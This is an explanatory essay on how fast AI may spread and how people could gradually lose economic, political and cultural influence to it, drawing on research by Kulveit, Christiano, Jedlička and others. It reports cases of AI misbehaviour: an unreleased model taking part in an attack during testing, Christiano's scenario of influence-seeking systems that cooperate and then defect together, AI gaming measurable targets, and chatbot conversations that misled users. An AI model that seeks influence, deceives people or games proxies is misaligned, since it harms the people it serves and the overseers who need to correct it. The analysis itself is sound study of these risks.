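Current figures offer some support to both sides. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. A later survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that the share of work hours rose from 4.1 percent to 5.7 percent in the nine months to August 2025. If it kept growing at that percentage rate, people would be using AI during half of all work hours by about 2030. Adoption usually slows as it reaches less enthusiastic people, so the date is probably later, but growth on that scale would be much faster than electrification.

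Software is one of the industries where AI is easiest to adopt. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI went from reviewing a minority of code changes to reviewing most of them in about a year, which is the speed the AI Futures Project expects from bold adopters. Yet Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that developers with AI tools wrote much more code but published only somewhat more software, and that total use of new apps did not rise. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this gap between using a tool and getting useful products from it.

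The evidence from AI companies favours the AI Futures Project. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's own use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of progress in methods does little to directly determine AI's effects, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. The attack on Hugging Face is a clear counterexample, because an unreleased model took part in it during an internal test.

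Slow adoption therefore does little to help the people who check the most advanced systems. It may even mislead politicians, who are more likely to notice how AI is changing offices and shops than what it can do in a laboratory.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both camps describe AI as a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed such systems within the next decade, the result would not be normal. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors who took part gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't emerge from a laboratory alone, because it would need long experience of the real world.

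Some expectations that the two camps shared already look doubtful. Both assumed that AI would not work independently for long periods before strong AGI, but by late 2026 the best models could complete about half of METR's week-long test tasks. Both also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts may have already proved that wrong, depending on how much guidance the model received and how many of the results hold up. These surprises don't show that adoption will speed up too, because both camps agreed that reliability on everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, might lag behind test scores.

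### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate fast progress by imagining the technology and events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first atomic bomb test, and the Second World War lasts about seven months.

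If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. In the model above, a and h would both rise tenfold, and people would face each level of difficulty with the same capacity as before. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of normal technological progress during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

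Rapid progress would cause the most trouble for fixed procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days in advance. If technology moved ten times as fast, as much would change in those 15 days as now changes in five months. Officials could shorten the notice, but outside experts would still need time to read the evidence.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in less than a decade is likely, because AI's total research capacity is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Whether that happens depends largely on whether AI can do research without humans. In the earlier example with the research equation, AI that replaced human researchers entirely raised technological growth to 10 percent a year, so a decade brought as much progress as a century at the normal rate of 1 percent. When every result still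 needed a fixed amount of human work, long-run growth stayed below 1 percent.

The speedup would also vary by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. Officials who oversee drug trials might have years to adjust to changes that reach officials in computer security within months.

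## How people could lose influence even if AI advances slowly

If AI takes over much of the work of checking other AI, a society can handle problems that would overwhelm the people in it. But the more AI does, the less the results depend on those people. Hospitals might cure more patients and courts might clear their backlogs while doctors, judges and voters have less and less say in how either works.

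People could even become richer and less important at the same time. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of an economy's income, and total income then grows by 10 percent a year while wages grow by 2 percent. After t years, the share that goes to wages is

60 percent × (1.02 / 1.10)^t

After thirty years, wages are 1.8 times as high, but their share has fallen to about 6 percent. Many people might be content with that. Their children's lives would depend on who controls the other 94 percent, and on whether wage earners could still influence those who do.

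### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture in small steps, without any sudden takeover. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's labour, taxes, consent and attention.
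3. AI can supply more and more of what they need from people.
4. Organisations that replace people with AI do better in competition, so the replacement continues even if nobody wants the overall result.
5. As institutions come to need people less, people find it harder to steer them, and a loss of influence over one makes the others harder to correct.
6. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to shape their future, and eventually even to secure what they need to live.

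According to this argument, people could lose influence even if every AI system does exactly what the company or ministry using it wants. The software company that let AI review most of its code was trying to meet an output target, and reduced human influence only as a side effect. People could also lose influence if progress is slow, because slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would delay the replacement of people without removing the reasons for it.

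Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating a decision does not disempower people if they can take it back, replace the system or reform the institution that uses it. A city that lets software time its traffic lights loses little influence if its engineers can switch to another program next week, but much more if nobody on its staff still understands the junctions and the only supplier can refuse changes.

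The claim that institutions serve people because they need them is hard to test, because no modern society has been able to do without most of its people. The best evidence comes from cases where an institution stopped needing people for one purpose.

### The economy

Companies produce what customers will pay for, and most people pay out of their wages. If AI did most of the work, more of the spending would come from shareholders, governments and companies that buy chips and electricity for their own AI. Production would shift towards what those buyers want. Managers would also have reason to leave more investment decisions to AI, because waiting for a person to decide would cost them money.

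Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, people live well but control a shrinking share of resources. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably afford necessities because others outbid them for land and energy.

Something like the second has happened to people whose labour lost value relative to food. *Poverty and Famines* (1981), by the economist Amartya Sen, examines the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps three million people. Sen estimated that the food supply was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years. Wartime spending had raised prices, and rural labourers whose wages lagged behind could not buy enough. Other scholars think the shortage was worse than Sen estimated. Even so, the famine shows that a market can move food to those with money while others starve, and that a government that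 isn't accountable to the victims may let it happen.

Labour's share of income could help show whether people are losing influence to AI. In American business it was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the twentieth century and about 54 percent in late 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of that fall came before large language models, and economists also blame foreign competition and the market power of large firms. Better evidence would be a further fall concentrated in the industries that use AI most, or growth in the amount of money that AI systems spend without anyone's approval.

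### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the armed forces. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. A government that could tax a few AI companies and run its offices and police with machines would depend much less on its citizens' cooperation.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with rentier states, which live on revenue from natural resources. Saudi Arabia doesn't tax its citizens' wages, and they don't elect its government. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data from 113 countries and found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic, after he allowed for other differences. But Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that greater reliance on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian.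 Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and still is.

Good institutions can apparently last for decades after a state stops needing taxpayers. But oil revenue replaces only taxes. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, ministries and army, whereas AI might replace the staff of all three.

Rulers can't be certain that soldiers will obey an order to fire on a crowd. Replacing soldiers with machines could remove that uncertainty, and protesters could lose influence as a result. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig to demand reform. The East German security forces let them pass, and the government fell apart within weeks.

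Some governments have started to delegate important work to AI. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to draft and revise laws. Drafting a law is different from deciding whether to pass it, so a better warning sign would be officials who can't explain or overturn an automated decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme came close to this in the late 2010s, using simple software instead of AI. It wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 welfare recipients, who had to prove they didn't owe the money. A court challenge helped to end the scheme, and the government repaid what it had collected. Correcting the error took about four years, and was possible because lawyers, judges and journalists could still understand what the software did.

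### Culture

Until recently, ideas could spread only through people. A custom that left its followers unable to support themselves or raise children therefore tended to die out with them. The Shakers, an American religious community that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have two or three. AI could keep producing harmful songs, arguments and friendships as long as they hold people's attention. Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is largely sceptical, calls this a great point and agrees that culture no longer has to keep people productive once human labour is obsolete.

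The amount of AI-made material is by itself a poor measure of its influence, and what people read, hear and believe is a better one. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that AI had generated about a third of the songs it received each day, but that AI-generated songs accounted for only about 0.5 percent of listening.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more direct evidence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used privacy-preserving software to search for three kinds of risk: that a user would come to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values. Severe risk of false belief, the most common of the three, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some other conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send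 word for word. A few later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a bad sign if companies train models to earn approval. The trend is uncertain because the people leaving ratings may have changed over that period. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because they could rarely see what people did afterwards.

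Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that a bad decision about a relationship could be connected to the much larger problem of a society losing control of its culture. People who work with AI will probably outcompete people who don't before AI can compete alone. If the people using AI defer to it about what matters, as well as how to do their work, human values could lose influence even while people still do that work.

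### How one loss makes the next harder to repair

People can now use one kind of influence to protect another. American factory workers with little bargaining power over safety used votes and public pressure to win compensation for injuries. Consumers have boycotted companies that governments would not regulate.

Suppose AI then takes most jobs, and voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but most households now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Its revenue comes from AI companies, which can threaten to leave. Voters who want to resist would need reliable information and a way to organise, and they might get both from the same companies' AI. Some politicians may rely on it too. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches.

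The same connections could also protect people. People start with most of the money and all of the votes, and can use each to defend the other. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't establish that they must lose influence despite these advantages. Its more convincing claim is that relying on the state to replace lost wages leaves people with fewer alternatives if the state later fails them. A family with only a state payment has no savings or salary to live on if the payment stops.

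### Measurable goals

Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works by trying many possibilities and keeping those that score best, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure. People often want something harder to measure:

| Easy to measure | What people want |
|---|---|
| Reported crimes | Fewer crimes |
| How satisfied people say they are | Good lives |
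| Wealth on paper | Real control over resources |
| Whether an argument persuades someone | Whether it helps them find the truth |

Institutions had this problem long before AI. In 2014 inspectors found that police in England and Wales had failed to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them, and that pressure to improve the figures had contributed in some forces. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between such figures and what they are meant to measure, because it can find many more ways to improve a figure. A police force that relied on AI might learn to discourage complaints, and investors might own profitable companies while AI advisers misled them about what their money achieved.

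He expects people to fix such failures at first by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to fix without AI, which also works towards measurable goals. Populist movements push for reform but aim at the wrong targets. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile many people do get richer, so thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong.

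The second half of the post describes AI systems that seek influence themselves. Training rewards good performance, and a system that wanted influence would perform well to get it. Such systems might cooperate until a war or cyberattack weakened human control, then all stop cooperating at once. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce them. This scenario is closer to a sudden takeover, though years of growing dependence on AI would help make it possible.

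His account of measurable goals depends on AI pursuing the wrong thing. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people would lose influence even if every AI system served the organisation that runs it. This makes the later argument harder to establish, but also more worrying if it holds, because better-behaved AI would not be enough to prevent the decline.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that societies would decline so quietly. He argues that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and treat people as onlookers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, he says, each effect causes further decline and nothing slows it. People have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023,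 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

Jedlička also thinks people will react both to what AI does and to what they expect it to do. If enough people believe that machines will soon surpass humanity, the resulting conflict could redirect or stop AI development before that happens. He calls such a break a social singularity. Local opposition to American data centres fits his argument on a small scale. He adds that the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions that a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

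Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is implausible, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the army suppressed the textile workers. The farm workers did better. In *Captain Swing* (1969), Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines never returned on the old scale, although the authorities had hanged 19 of the rioters. Jedlička concedes that failed uprisings can strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out.

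Timing may decide whether resistance works. The Hollywood writers struck for 148 days and won limits on AI because studios couldn't yet make good programmes without them. The same strike might achieve little once studios no longer need writers. Slower progress would therefore give people more years in which refusing to work still hurts employers, a benefit that the model of load and capacity leaves out.

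### Owners and voters

A simpler objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, so shareholders or voters who disliked the results could order a change. Davidson argues that loyal AI would leave somebody in charge. He finds gradual disempowerment convincing only in versions where AI pursues its own ends or a few people gain power at everyone else's expense.

Most people would lose power whether it passed to a small group of people or to AI systems. The difference matters for policy because competition law and constitutional limits can restrain powerful people, but nobody knows whether they would restrain AI systems with aims of their own. Share ownership is already very unequal, with the richest tenth of American households holding nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares.

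People can also keep formal control after they lose real control. British monarchs still approve every law, but none has refused since 1708. The monarchs noticed they were losing power, however. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and opponents drove out James II in 1688. This history therefore gives little reason to think that owners and voters would give up real control without resisting.

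Pensioners are a better counterexample to the idea that influence depends on work. Most no longer have jobs, yet British governments have protected the state pension since 2011 by raising it each year by at least the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 percent, with one partial exception. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and they also have support from workers, who have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. If almost nobody worked, people might still be able to protect their incomes by voting, but they would have to do it without that support, and no country has tried this.

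### Loyal AI for everyone

People might keep their influence if each had a loyal AI to explain laws, manage investments and negotiate for them. For example, an owner who can't understand a company's accounts could ask an AI adviser as capable as the AI that wrote them.

Even if individuals have AI, companies and governments could probably afford more of it. Today someone who sues a large company may face more and better lawyers, but human ability limits how much better those lawyers can be. If more computing power produced better reasoning, the company's AI could be much more capable than the claimant's. A company can also give thousands of AI systems the same goal, whereas millions of citizens want different things.

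This disadvantage isn't inevitable. Good advisers could make it easier for citizens to find allies and agree on a compromise, and a case with an obvious answer doesn't need the best lawyer. An adviser that loses some negotiations may still be useful if it warns its owner in time to vote, sell shares or complain. But these warnings help only while people still have votes and property that others must respect.

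### Jobs, income and power

Comparative advantage is a standard reason for economists to expect human work to survive. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce. The economist Noah Smith applied this idea to AI in a 2024 essay. He argues that as long as computing power is scarce, people will use it where it adds most and leave other work to humans.

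Suppose an hour of computing can answer 20 customer calls or write 1,000 lines of code, while a person can answer four calls or write 10 lines in an hour. The AI is better at both. But each call costs 50 lines of code if the AI takes it and only 2.5 if the person does, so it makes sense to give the person the calls. No employer will pay more for this than the AI would charge:

highest hourly wage = 4 × (price of an hour of computing / 20)

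If computing costs $400 an hour, the person can earn up to $80. If more chips bring the price down to $10, the limit is $2. The person still has a comparative advantage in answering calls, and perhaps a job, but can't live on the wage. Smith acknowledges the related danger that AI could compete with people for energy and make necessities expensive. A chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* shows a simulated economy where wages rise for years, then collapse before AI can do everything.

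Well-paid workers may also have little power. Striking employees get their bargaining power from what it would cost to replace them. At the highest wage in the formula, a firm could replace its staff with AI at no extra cost, so even people earning $80 an hour would have little bargaining power.

These distinctions help explain why people who agree about job losses can disagree about the danger. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would go to a few people, whether the labour market would recover without government help, and whether the benefits justified the disruption. Better data could help answer the first two questions but can't settle the third.

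### Remedies and the steps they would break

Measuring human influence could give people time to respond, though it wouldn't stop any step by itself. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, as well as the share of major decisions that AI makes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even one limited to armed forces. They also need a way to tell when AI is helping people and when it is displacing them.

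If officials approve 98 percent of an AI's recommendations, the AI could be excellent, or the officials could be approving its advice without reading it. An auditor could test whether they read it by inserting a few deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials reject.

Legal limits on delegation would stop AI from replacing people in particular roles. European data-protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. But keeping a person in the process may achieve little. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what those policies expect of them. A rule could instead require that a person have the ability and time to decide the case without the AI.

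Limits on delegation to AI put a country at a disadvantage when its rivals don't adopt them. A country that bans AI from managing factories may lose its factories, and armies have even stronger reasons to copy one another. Courts, elections and domestic policing face much less foreign competition. For example, a country can insist on human judges without losing its trials to a neighbour. Limits on delegation are therefore most likely to last in these areas.

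Broad ownership of companies is meant to help people keep economic influence even if they lose their wages. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it to about $1,000, half of what the usual formula would have paid, and the state's supreme court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. A payment that politicians set each year can replace wages without giving people much power. Voting shares in citizens' own names would be harder to take away, though they too would depend on courts that protect property. Citizens would also need shares in new companies, because shares in existing companies may lose their value.

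AI advisers for citizens would help where people still have formal rights but can't follow events well enough to use them. Koçak and colleagues report that the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects personal assistants to block manipulative messages as spam filters block junk mail. This works only if the assistant serves its user, and a free one might instead serve the advertiser or government that pays for it. Legislators could give companies that provide AI advisers a legal duty to put users' interests first, similar to the one lawyers have to their clients. Sharma and colleagues' findings suggest that regulators shouldn't rely on user ratings to enforce this duty, because people gave higher ratings to some of the conversations most likely to mislead them.
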